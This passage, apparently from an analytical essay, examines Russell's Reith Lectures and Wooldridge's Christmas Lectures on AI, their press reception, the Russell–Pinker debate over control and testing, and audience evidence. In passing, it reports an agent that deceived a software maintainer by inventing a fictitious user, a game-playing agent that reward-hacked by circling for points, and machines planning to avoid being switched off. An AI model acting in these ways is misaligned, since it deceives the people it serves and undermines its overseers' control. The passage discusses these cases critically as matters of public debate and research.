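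Anderson had asked why the robot would keep its goal, and Russell answered only in part, by explaining how it would pursue that goal. He could have said that a machine trying to satisfy human preferences would have a reason to keep that aim, because it would satisfy them less well with a different one. His answer describes how the machine should work but doesn't show that it must work that way. If a robot never considers the right possibility about what people want, it will become more certain while remaining wrong.

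Anderson then asked whether the machine could just follow a fixed rule of always letting a human switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell said. "That would be a terrible idea." He asked the audience to imagine sending a five-year-old somewhere in a self-driving car. This is one of the most important qualifications to the scheme, and it came up only because Anderson asked.

Russell's Reith audiences had more time for questions, and some of their members knew a great deal. Russell (2021) delivered *The Biggest Event in Human History* in London and took questions from an audience that included the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom was the best-known thinker in the room on the control problem, and he agreed with Russell. Prospect describes his example of the problem, a superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and pulls the Earth apart for material.

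The Manchester audience was more likely to produce a debate, because some questioners came from the Ministry of Defence and its research agency, which had reasons to resist a ban on autonomous weapons. But Russell had about 25 times as long to speak as any questioner, and in under two minutes an expert can point out a difficulty but can't set out and defend a different policy.

### What demonstrations could and couldn't show

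Russell was on the radio, so listeners had to take his word for it when he said that a machine had learned something, whereas Wooldridge could show viewers drones learning to recognise structures in the lecture theatre. In the imitation game, the audience produced the evidence, and Wooldridge had told BBC Science Focus beforehand that he didn't know how it would turn out. The game had an advantage over an example in a talk, because speakers choose examples that support their point.

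Some of Wooldridge's questions also work only if people can see what he is asking about. The Royal Institution says he asked how the audience felt about someone kicking a robot dog. People in the theatre could notice whether they felt uncomfortable, whereas a radio lecturer could only describe the discomfort. Similarly, viewers who watch a convincing deepfake learn that they can be fooled, which they could easily deny if they had only heard about one.

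However, a demonstration can only show a machine that exists, so the format favours present dangers, such as a biased classifier or a false video, over future ones, such as a machine too capable for anyone to switch off. Russell's story about the oceans described a future danger without needing any working technology.

Wooldridge could still have demonstrated a small version of Russell's problem. In 2016 OpenAI published footage of a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, because circling scored more. Children who had just watched a dog earn treats would have understood what had gone wrong.

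Demonstrations also take up time and need a lot of people. The Royal Institution credits nine people and companies for the first lecture, and the three lectures together had 31, counting Freya the dog and her owner as one. If they took up half the airtime, each had less than three minutes on average. So Wooldridge's viewers met many more people than Russell's listeners did, but hardly any of them had time to develop an argument.

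### From four lectures to nine points

*Nine Things You Should Know About AI* runs to about 1,200 words, or roughly eight minutes read aloud. The BBC chose its material well in some respects. The article explains the standard model, includes the ocean example and the problem of driving, and gives Russell's main idea for a solution, that a machine should know it doesn't know what people want.

Most of the qualifications disappeared. Russell had said general-purpose AI was a long way off, but readers are told it is "not here yet", which could mean next year. They are also told that a humble machine will let people switch it off if they want to, and the exception for a child in a car is left out. Of the three principles, only the machine's uncertainty is clearly included. The third, that the machine learns what people want from their behaviour, is missing, so readers may wonder how it could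 learn this except by asking. Prospect, which had the space of a magazine article, printed all three principles.

The BBC also misdescribes a number when it says that a tenfold rise in gross domestic product is "equivalent to a cash value of 14 quadrillion dollars". That figure is Russell's estimate, rounded up, of what the extra income from every future year would be worth today. Anyone who took it for annual output would be wrong by a factor of nearly nineteen.

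The BBC's nine points include Russell's warning about autonomous weapons but omit the treaty he wanted. The fifth point is that such weapons are already on sale, with the Kargu 2 drone as the example. A one-line description of the second lecture, lower down the page, does refer to "a system of global control".

The point about jobs is similarly one-sided. It gives the argument behind Russell's paintbrushes but leaves out the wealth effect, the economists' reply that he described in the lecture. Instead it compares workers to the horses that lost their work in the early twentieth century, whose "new job" was to be pet food and glue. Unlike horses, people can vote, retrain and own shares in the companies that make the machines. Russell seems to have had some of this in mind, since he added that human workers "might not be so compliant".

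The ninth point is that AI has no endgame. Here the BBC includes an argument that summaries of the lectures seldom mention. Russell told listeners not to think of general-purpose AI as an arms race that one country can win. He compared it to a digital newspaper, because one person having a copy doesn't stop others from having one, and nobody benefits from owning more copies than anyone else.

The comparison works only if the owner lets others copy the newspaper. Russell concedes that the owners might hoard the technology, and a country that had it a year before its rivals could do a lot in that time. His argument is stronger as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do. If every country could eventually have the benefits, racing for them adds danger for little lasting gain.

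Publicity and headlines also dropped the conditions from Russell's warning. He and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The BBC quotes the sentence only as far as "the last", omitting the final clause, which is the subject of the fourth lecture.

The series announcement, published in CultBox's *Living with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), went further. It promised lectures on "the most profound change in human history" and described a world coming to depend on super-powerful AI. Russell's claim was about what would happen if researchers succeeded, and no super-powerful AI existed in 2021. The Day, a news service for schools, used the same phrase as the title of its article, *The most profound change in human history*, and told pupils that the first lecture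 added up to "an explosive warning". The BBC's own preview, in which its former technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones interviewed Russell, was titled "AI and why people should be scared". Two years later Cellan-Jones appeared in the second lecture of Wooldridge's series, which was meant to show that there was nothing to be afraid of.

### Rutherford and Fry

Besides the full lectures and a page of highlights, Radio 4 listeners had a discussion series, the BBC's *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*. Adam Rutherford, a geneticist, and Hannah Fry, a mathematician, discussed each lecture with guests. The four programmes were about 28 minutes each and added nearly two hours in total. The BBC (2021) broadcast the first at 11:00 on 1 December, two hours after Russell's opening lecture began, so listeners could hear both in one morning.

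The guests filled some of the gaps in Russell's expertise. For the programme on warfare, the presenters invited Ulrike Franke, who studied the future of war at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Azeem Azhar, a writer and podcaster, and the AI scholar Kate Crawford joined the first programme, where one question was whether "we all watched too many sci-fi movies". The BBC's description of the third programme includes the question of whether it would be such a bad thing if AI did many of the jobs, which Russell could have discussed more in his lecture on work.

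Russell's proposal is harder to recognise in the publicity for the last programme, with Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*. The BBC (2021) asks whether machines should follow "a really, really long list of rules" or a set of broad moral principles, and whose morals people should pick. Russell had instead proposed a machine that would start with no moral code and learn what people prefer. At TED he had said that by values he meant only how people would like their lives to be, not anything "goody-goody". But the question of whose morals to pick still arises in his scheme when two people prefer different things.

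The companion series was designed more to explain Russell's ideas than to oppose them. Its presenters promised "irreverent insights", and its guests could disagree with Russell, but he wasn't there to answer.

### The costs of length

For most of four hours, Radio 4's audience heard one view from Russell, the person best placed to argue for it. An opposing lecturer with even half an hour could have pressed Steven Pinker's objection, quoted in Prospect, that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would hardly give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". Russell would then have had to explain why tests might fail, one of the most important steps in his argument and a problem researchers were still struggling with five years later. Wooldridge had no opposing lecturer either. He invited Russell into his third programme, but only as one of ten contributors to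 an hour that Wooldridge led.

Long series also take time to reach the public. The BBC recorded the Manchester lecture on 3 November 2021 and broadcast it on 8 December, five weeks later. Wooldridge gave one of his lectures on 12 December 2023, about two weeks before BBC Four showed the series. Neither delay did much damage, since the argument of the Manchester lecture starts with Aristotle and would not go out of date in five weeks. A lecturer on AI can do little about developments after the broadcast, such as ChatGPT, which appeared within a year of Russell's.

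The greater drawback was the demand on listeners. To follow Russell's whole argument on Radio 4, they had to set aside an hour at nine o'clock on four Wednesday mornings, wait for the repeats, which began on a Friday evening in February, or download the podcast. The World Service version was slightly shorter, with 50 minutes for the fourth lecture instead of 58 (Russell, 2021). Anyone who heard only the first programme learned about the problem but not the remedy, because Russell left his own design until the last programme, three weeks later. In his TED talk, he had moved from the problem to the three principles in about a minute.

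## Reviews and expert responses

Several reviewers gave their verdicts before Russell set out his remedy on 22 December 2021. The New Statesman published its review in an issue dated 1 December, the day of the first broadcast, and described only that lecture in detail. The Herald, the Church Times and The Day also discussed only the first lecture. *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), a University of Surrey press release with comments from two professors, came out on the day of the third lecture. Prospect, the internet policy network APC and the Socialist Standard, a British socialist magazine, covered more of the series.

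Journalists, academics and campaigners wrote the few published reviews, often based on only one of four programmes, so the reviews are poor evidence of what the public thought of the lectures. They are more useful as a source of objections, because the merit of an objection doesn't depend on who raises it.

### The press on the first lecture

The New Statesman called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". The Herald took from the same programme the "good news" that the machines "aren't about to take over", then retold the story of Rutherford and Szilard as a caveat. Its columnist seemed to doubt people more than machines. In response to Russell's hope that society would think through the consequences in time, the columnist pointed out that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had just talked about Peppa Pig in a speech to business leaders. Prospect described Russell as neither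 an "over-optimistic Pollyanna" nor a "doomsaying Cassandra", and a Guardian editorial used the series to call for regulation.

Reviewers accepted Russell's claim that social media algorithms make people more extreme, and so more predictable, more readily than his other claims, though he had little evidence for it. The New Statesman quoted his account and added, "We've all witnessed the results." Neither its reviewer nor the more cautious one at the Church Times asked how Russell knew what the algorithms had learned.

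The Church Times reviewer turned Russell's definition of intelligence round. If people are intelligent to the extent that they achieve their objectives, the reviewer suggested, perhaps they are also stupid to the extent that they will do anything to achieve them. The reviewer's example was a couple in another Radio 4 programme who were having no luck with a sperm donor and had begun to consider desperate measures. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, says something similar about machines, but as an objection to Russell.

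### Would a brilliant machine misread its orders?

Prospect quotes Pinker as saying that stories of runaway AI require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through elementary misunderstandings. The magazine's reviewer thought Pinker had raised a good question about whether a superintelligence that can't attune itself to what others want is really so smart, but was less sure that he was right.

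Russell had already answered this objection in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on *Human Compatible*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand them perfectly well. The problems would affect things that people value but had left out of its goals, so the machine would have no reason to care. Greater intelligence won't necessarily give a machine better aims, just as making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason can't supply our goals.

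Russell's answer refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but a more practical version of Pinker's point still holds. If a machine understands what people mean, engineers could try to make it act on that meaning. Language models in 2026 usually understand ordinary requests, including much that the user left unsaid, so a machine seems less likely to cause an accident by taking a request too literally than it did in 2021. But the agent that deceived a software maintainer in the British test in 2026 also understood people, well enough to invent a second user to argue its case. The hard part is getting a machine to use its understanding the way people want, which Pinker assumes comes with intelligence.

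### One goal or a thousand

Pinker and Russell had debated the matter in June 2020 on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat*. Pinker said that stories like that of the paperclip machine refute themselves, because the machine has a single goal, while even stupid artefacts have several. A car has to get from A to B, but its makers also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He called a system that pursued one goal regardless of everything else "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent".

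Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". He argued that however many goals a machine has, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if the list of goals is incomplete. His example was the colour of the sky, which lists of human values omit because nobody is proposing to change it, although many people would be upset if somebody turned it orange with pink stripes. He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme.

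Suppose a machine can divide 100 units of resources among four things, and the value people get from each is the square root of the units it receives. An even split gives people a total value of 4 × √25 = 20. If the designer lists only three of the four, the machine gives each of those 33.3 units and the fourth nothing. Its score, which counts only the listed three, rises from 3 × √25 = 15 to 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3, while the total value to people falls from 20 to about 17.3. The loss is much worse if the fourth thing is oxygen. Even if the designer listed 999 things out of 1,000, the machine would still give nothing to the one left out.

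Pinker's car example supports Russell's argument better than Pinker's own. Cars had been in use for more than half a century before manufacturers widely fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s, because the original designers had not made clean air a requirement. Engineers could correct the omission because a car can't resist being redesigned.

Pinker also denied that an intelligent system must protect itself. He noted that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings. Both examples are consistent with Russell's claim, which is only that a machine able to plan will protect itself when surviving serves its objective. A phone doesn't plan, and the bee's death helps to defend its colony.

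The first Reith Lecture had largely answered the objection about single goals. In its story about acidic oceans, the delegates try to avoid setting a narrow objective but still forget to account for oxygen.

### Why not just test it?

The lecture did less to answer the other half of Pinker's objection, that no sane engineer would give an untested machine control of anything important. On the podcast, Pinker argued that safe AI is simply AI that works, and quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges.

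Russell supported testing but thought it would not give much confidence. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in multiplication, though the fault was actually in division. A test of a very capable machine would also have to cover everything the machine might do to the outside world.

Testing alone could not come close to establishing the level of safety Russell wants. In the 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure that *p* is below one in 100 million, engineers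 would need about 300 million trials without a failure, and the machine would have to behave in those trials as it does in use.

Pinker's comparison with bridges assumes knowledge that AI researchers still lack. Engineers establish that a bridge is safe by using a theory of loads and materials to predict what it will do under weights nobody has put on it. There is no comparable theory for large neural networks.

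Pinker replied that the same messy world that makes a machine's failures hard to foresee would also stop it from becoming all-powerful, because it would have to run experiments at the speed of natural processes. This is a strong argument against a machine mastering everything overnight. It is weaker against loss of control in general, because a machine would only need to outdo the people trying to stop it.

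Russell and Pinker drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Russell wrote that between 1991 and 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity a year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster, and argued that an industry that neglects its risks loses its benefits. He dismissed Pinker's trust in a "culture of safety", arguing that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Pinker answered that fear of nuclear power did more damage than the accidents, because it kept countries from replacing fossil fuels, which kill far more people. Both could be right, but if the public does overreact to disasters, the best way to save a useful technology is to prevent them, which favours Russell's approach.

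Russell also told a story about Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, who had said that one would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked whether LeCun meant an objective like maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said it had been the wrong objective. Russell won the exchange, but it also shows a company noticing a bad objective and changing it. It is also awkward that Russell still used click maximisation as his main example in the first Reith Lecture, eighteen months later.

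Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer than their arguments suggest. Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible that we will be destroyed by superintelligent AI". He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict the technology or learn to make it safe. In his 2022 essay, however, he called loss of control under the standard model "almost inevitable". The two statements are compatible if the essay describes what would happen if nobody changed course.

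By December 2025 Russell sounded less hopeful. He told his interviewer that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The interview cites a risk estimate of 10 per cent from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Spread over a century, that is 0.1 per cent a year, and dividing it by the risks Russell considers acceptable gives exactly his ratio. But the ratio is no more reliable than the 10 per cent figure, which is an executive's guess.

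### Is general intelligence a clear target?

Prospect's reviewer doubted that anyone knows what general-purpose intelligence is, and warned against imagining a mind as a set of modules that engineers can add or leave out, since no known mind is like that. The reviewer added that a machine with all human abilities might also need feelings, empathy and perhaps consciousness, in which case it would deserve moral consideration.

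Some critics say that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued this, and Russell replied that by the same reasoning people can't be called smarter than chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories. Even so, chimpanzees depend on people for their survival.

Russell conceded on the podcast that researchers still need to work out what generality means. He suggested starting with a problem that machines already solve better than people, such as Go, and relaxing the restrictions one at a time. A Go player can see the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses among a couple of hundred moves. In ordinary life, people can't see much of what is going on, learn the rules as they go and have far more possible actions. Russell counts about 600 muscles, each of which could act perhaps ten times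 a second, or 21.6 million muscle actions in an hour. A machine that could cope with all of this would be general in the sense that matters for control, regardless of whether it had an inner life.

His answer has held up better than Prospect's doubt. By 2026 developers had built systems that write, program, prove theorems and plan, without first settling what general intelligence is or trying to give the systems emotions.

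Prospect's reviewer asked why anyone should want one machine to do everything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that people need tools, not artificial humans, and separate tools for designing bridges and teaching children to read would be easier to control. Russell argues in his essay that generality makes the benefits so large, because a general-purpose system could carry out a whole project that now takes many specialists and subcontractors. That explains why companies want such a system, but not why the public should accept the danger. In 2021 Russell regarded the momentum towards building one as unstoppable. By October 2025 he had signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it could be done safely, which suggests that he had come to take the option of not building it more seriously.

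The *Prospect* reviewer's last doubt was about the three principles, which reminded the reviewer of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Most of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) are about how the laws go wrong. Russell answered this in the fourth lecture, where he dismissed Asimov's laws as unworkable. Asimov's robots obey fixed commands, while Russell's machine keeps revising its estimate of what people want. There is still a real resemblance, because Russell's scheme also has gaps, such as the machine's starting assumptions.

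### An assumed loss of control

Adrian Hilton, who directs an institute for "people-centred" AI at the University of Surrey, complained that the third lecture "carried the implied assumption that we will lose control to machines". He said people have the power and the responsibility to design AI that works with them as a team and leaves them the final say on questions of human values.

Hilton was commenting on a lecture about jobs. A week later, Russell spent a whole programme on designing machines that would stay under human control, which answered most of this objection. The remaining disagreement is about how hard that task is. In an article for Scientific American, Russell had already written that teamwork is not feasible "unless machines share the goals of humans". A manager who makes every final decision is not really in charge if they learn about the options only from an assistant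 with other aims.

His colleague Iis Tussyadiah, a professor of intelligent systems in service, agreed with Russell that people would still be in demand for work with other people. She also asked whether AI might manage how humans serve other humans, which his account leaves open. If a program scheduled a carer's visits and timed them to the minute, she would keep her job but lose much of the judgement that makes a human carer worth having.

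### Companies and capitalism

The business think tank Tomorrow's Company responded to the first lecture with *Guilty* (2021), which argues that the threat comes more from companies' narrow objectives than from AI. John Naughton makes a related point in an Observer column, *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences*, in which the artificial intelligences are corporations. Russell had also used the comparison, crediting it on the podcast to the computer scientist Danny Hillis. He described the fossil fuel industry as a kind of superintelligent machine that maximises profit and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

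In *Pathfinders*, the World Socialist Movement's column in the *Socialist Standard*, PJS calls the lectures "excellent" but asks why Russell blamed only certain industries. PJS sees capitalism as a whole as the runaway machine, which destroys people and the planet in pursuit of profit, not out of hatred. Under common ownership, PJS argues, developers would have no reason to guard their knowledge, and the world could agree on standards, which could include Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences.

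PJS accepts Russell's design but doubts that capitalism would let anyone adopt it. Common ownership would change who chooses a machine's objective, but it wouldn't make the objective complete. The Chernobyl disaster happened at a state-owned reactor, where no shareholders were pressing the operators for profit. PJS has a better case against Russell's advice to change the rules that companies follow. If the fossil fuel industry could outwit everyone for a century, as Russell says, AI companies may outwit legislators too.

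Russell's later remarks support this. In the 2025 interview, he explained why the heads of AI companies had not signed the letter calling for a ban: "The investors are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts." The lectures had discussed corporate objectives but not how anyone would overcome corporate power.

Some responses reveal more about the responders' views than about the lectures. In *By far the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the third lecture, the financial broadcaster Share Radio found Russell's conclusions discouraging and regretted that he had not come across its own proposals for "disintermediated egalitarian capitalism". Like the socialist, it responded to his account of lost jobs with a remedy it already favoured.

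### The years before general-purpose AI

AI researchers have often told Russell that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He thought Ng's comparison would be fairer if people were already moving to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

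Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed experts and reported that most put superintelligence more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni, pointed out that the same answers could support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". In 2020 Russell was reasonably confident that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century, which was later than most of his colleagues expected.

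APC had nearly the opposite worry. It agreed people should prepare for general-purpose AI, but warned against comparing today's narrow systems with a distant future as if no time would pass in between. Regulatory decisions made now limit later choices. APC wanted more attention to who would control the machines in the meantime and asked, for example, whether governments would use AI to improve public services or to cut their cost.

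Russell gave half the series to weapons and jobs, both of which AI can affect before it becomes general-purpose, and APC used his lecture on weapons to illustrate its own point, so the complaint that he neglected the near future is only partly fair. He said much less about how one stage of AI development would lead to the next, such as whether a government that had come to depend on a company's systems could still regulate that company when the systems became more dangerous.

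### Poorer countries

APC, many of whose members work in poorer countries, also thought Russell was too optimistic about governments working together. It mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, and the gap in power that leaves most countries in the global South with little say in how the world manages new technology.

Much of Russell's hope for AI does concern poorer countries. His estimate of what success would be worth is based on raising living standards for everyone on Earth. On the podcast he said that many African countries have health budgets of less than $10 per person a year, so a whole country's budget might only be enough to train one neurosurgeon in the United States. He imagined AI making such services, and railways linking villages to nearby cities, almost free.

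In this picture, though, people in poorer countries receive what others have built, and they could do little to stop the owners from hoarding it. His lecture on work raises another problem for them. Several countries grew richer by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers, and cheap robots could remove that option before the free services arrive.

The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons support APC's criticism of the lectures, because a few military powers prevailed over the many states that wanted binding rules. Russell had done less to answer this criticism than any other.

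### Responses to Wooldridge

Published assessments of Wooldridge's lectures are scarce. Most coverage either appeared before the broadcasts, like his interview with BBC Science Focus, or listed where to watch them. Smith, writing for the AI news site AIhub in January 2024, described the liquid-filled neuron and the dog but did not evaluate the lectures. *Prof Mike Wooldridge's Royal Institution Christmas Lecture*, a notice from AISB, a British society of AI researchers, said seeing it live was "probably a great way to wrap up the year".

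One likely reason is the kind of programme Wooldridge made. He mostly explained how things work, whereas Russell put forward a disputed thesis, which a columnist can argue with after hearing it once. The best judges of an explanation for teenagers are teachers who have tried it on a class. Their views would be more informative than a newspaper review, but they seldom publish them.

AI researchers protested loudly when Kevin Warwick gave the Christmas Lectures in 2000, and AISB's friendly notice suggests a warmer reception for Wooldridge. The notice is only weak evidence, because linking to a lecture does not mean endorsing everything in it.

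A critic could still make a reasonable case that Wooldridge played down the risk of extinction. Learning on Screen's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* (2023), a catalogue entry for the third programme, describes the fears that AI has raised as "some justified, others not". A lecturer has to give reasons for dismissing a fear, and the programme covered so many subjects that it had little time for this. Wooldridge gave his reasons for rejecting the extinction scenario mainly in interviews with magazines and websites, which few of the teenagers watching are likely to have read. Somebody who thinks extinction far-fetched could just as reasonably complain that discussing it left less time for bias and deepfakes.

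## What is known about listeners and viewers

More than 1.6 million people in Britain watched Wooldridge's lectures on BBC Four or iPlayer within 30 days of the broadcasts, according to the Royal Institution's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2024. The lectures were the channel's second most-watched factual series of the year, but the trustees called the figure disappointing for such a topical subject. The audience was about 45 per cent smaller than for the previous year's lectures, on forensic science, which drew 2.9 million, also within 30 days, according to the Royal Institution's *Our impact 2022-23*.

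That 2.9 million is probably the source of the "3 million views a year" that the Royal Institution advertised before Wooldridge's series. The advertised figure is nearly double the 1.6 million reported for his series, and even 1.6 million may overstate how many different people watched. The institution uses "views" in its publicity and "viewers" in its reports. If it added up the audiences for the three programmes, it counted a person who watched all three as three viewers, and the true number could be as low as about 530,000.

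The same publicity's figure of 60,000 students taking part in related activities also describes the Christmas Lectures in general. For the AI series, the institution gave schools 200 free tickets, streamed the filming to 25 other venues, and offered schools just under 800 free kits for a debate on whether AI's benefits will outweigh its risks. If every kit reached one class of 30, about 24,000 students would have taken part, but the trustees do not report how many schools used them.

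The lectures are also free on YouTube. The Royal Institution's *Impact report 2023-24* gives 46 million views for the year, but that total covers every video on its channel. The view count for the second lecture is also unreliable, because the Royal Institution re-uploaded it after the first version kept freezing. A short clip called "How to fool ChatGPT", which the institution had released the year before, drew more than 10 million views, over six times the lectures' television audience, but a view of a clip may last only a few seconds.

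The BBC does not seem to have published an audience figure for Russell's lectures. People could hear them on Radio 4, the World Service or BBC Sounds, so a rating for the Wednesday morning broadcasts would leave out many listeners. The BBC's *Annual Report and Accounts 21/22* gives 1.54 billion plays on BBC Sounds that year, but this total covers all its radio, music and podcasts. The published figures do not show which of the two lecturers reached more people.

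### People who chose to comment

Few listeners have commented publicly. Vertigo (2021), a member of a science-fiction forum, copied the BBC's announcement into a thread, *2021 Reith Lectures*, which shows no replies. McCarty, an emeritus professor, objected to Russell's definition of intelligence. Fitton, the retired GP, mostly quoted Russell with approval. He also highlighted an audience question about whether every AI centre should have a resident philosopher or ethicist. Russell replied that what works is a real conversation between designers and ethicists.

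The fourth listener, Robin Pomeroy, presented the World Economic Forum podcast on which Russell appeared. He told Russell that after a couple of weeks of the lectures, "I feel like I'm an expert in it now". He may have been being polite to a guest, and the remark describes how confident he felt, not necessarily how much he had learned. Four people, one of whom only passed on an announcement, can't represent an audience of unknown size.

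The Royal Institution's impact report quotes a BBC Four viewer who watched with children and found Wooldridge's lectures "so well explained". The institution chose the comment for a report that also appeals for support, so it was unlikely to choose a critical one.

Schoolchildren left a much fuller record in an online question-and-answer scheme that the institution commissioned to follow the lectures, which ran from 8 January to 9 February 2024. According to I'm Scientist's *AI Zone Report January 2024* (2024), 714 students from 23 schools logged in and exchanged 8,871 lines of text with 36 scientists in 40 live chats. Five schools and colleges supplied 509 of the students. Teachers booked the chats for their classes, so students may have taken part without watching Wooldridge.

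One student asked how AI could be biased when it doesn't have a personality, and a scientist explained that it copies the biases in the data people give it. Others asked what happens to the information people type into ChatGPT, which jobs use AI most, and whether the scientists liked sport. None of the eight sample questions in the report is about machines escaping control, although the organisers selected the samples. Fraser Smith, the scientist who won the students' vote, recalled questions about whether AI could have emotions or be conscious.

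### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring what people knew or believed before and after either series. The Royal Institution asked its young theatre audience about the 2022 lectures, and 97 per cent felt their understanding of forensics had increased. This survey covered a different series and only a small part of its audience. It also asked for people's impressions and did not test their knowledge, and people who have just enjoyed a show are likely to say they learned from it.

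Researchers at the University of the West of England (UWE Bristol) spent 18 months evaluating earlier Christmas Lectures. UWE Bristol's *Evaluation of the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* reports that the demonstrations were a highlight in the theatre and on television, and recommends involving more of the audience actively. According to UWE Bristol's *Academics work with Royal Institution to broaden appeal of flagship science series*, some adult viewers thought the lectures focused too much on the young, and the researchers suggested a companion lecture for adults. These findings help explain why Wooldridge's format works, but they don't show what anyone concluded about AI.

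Later opinion polls can't show whether the lectures changed people's views. ChatGPT came out between the two series, and newspapers and broadcasters covered AI heavily from then on, so a change in opinion after 2021 could have many causes. American polls have consistently found more concern than excitement about AI, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes in a review of earlier surveys, but very few of the people polled can have heard Russell or Wooldridge.

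A national poll would also be too imprecise to detect any effect, even if nothing else had happened. Wooldridge's 1.6 million viewers were about 2.4 per cent of the British population. If he had changed the minds of one viewer in ten, the national result would have moved by 0.24 percentage points, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Researchers would have had to question viewers and similar people who had not watched. Better still, they could have asked a random half of a large group to watch.

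### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Wooldridge's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from other AI risks is common. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, in which the editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they were right, Russell's first lecture might have left listeners less worried about biased software and faked videos, even though he mentioned both.

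*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In one version, such talk brings hype and investment to AI, which then draw attention away from that harm. The paper suggests a simpler history, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. It also questions whether more hype would necessarily distract anyone, but concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from existing harm.

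The best experimental evidence is about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. A control group saw no headlines, and everyone else saw five with their opening lines, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

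Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
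| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, testing each at that level would still produce three or four false positives on average.

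The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance and was not reproduced in the third study. The plausible range for the third study's estimate, calculated from its reported p-value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

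This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes a person care less about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't address much of Wooldridge's complaint, which was about public debate, where time is limited. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank dangers in the earlier studies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction, accepting the finding about individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

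Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they studied what moves people rather than what is true or important. Their advice fits Bregman's Reith Lecture better than it fits Russell's first, because Bregman spent longer on AI companions than on machines escaping control.

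### An hour at Harvard

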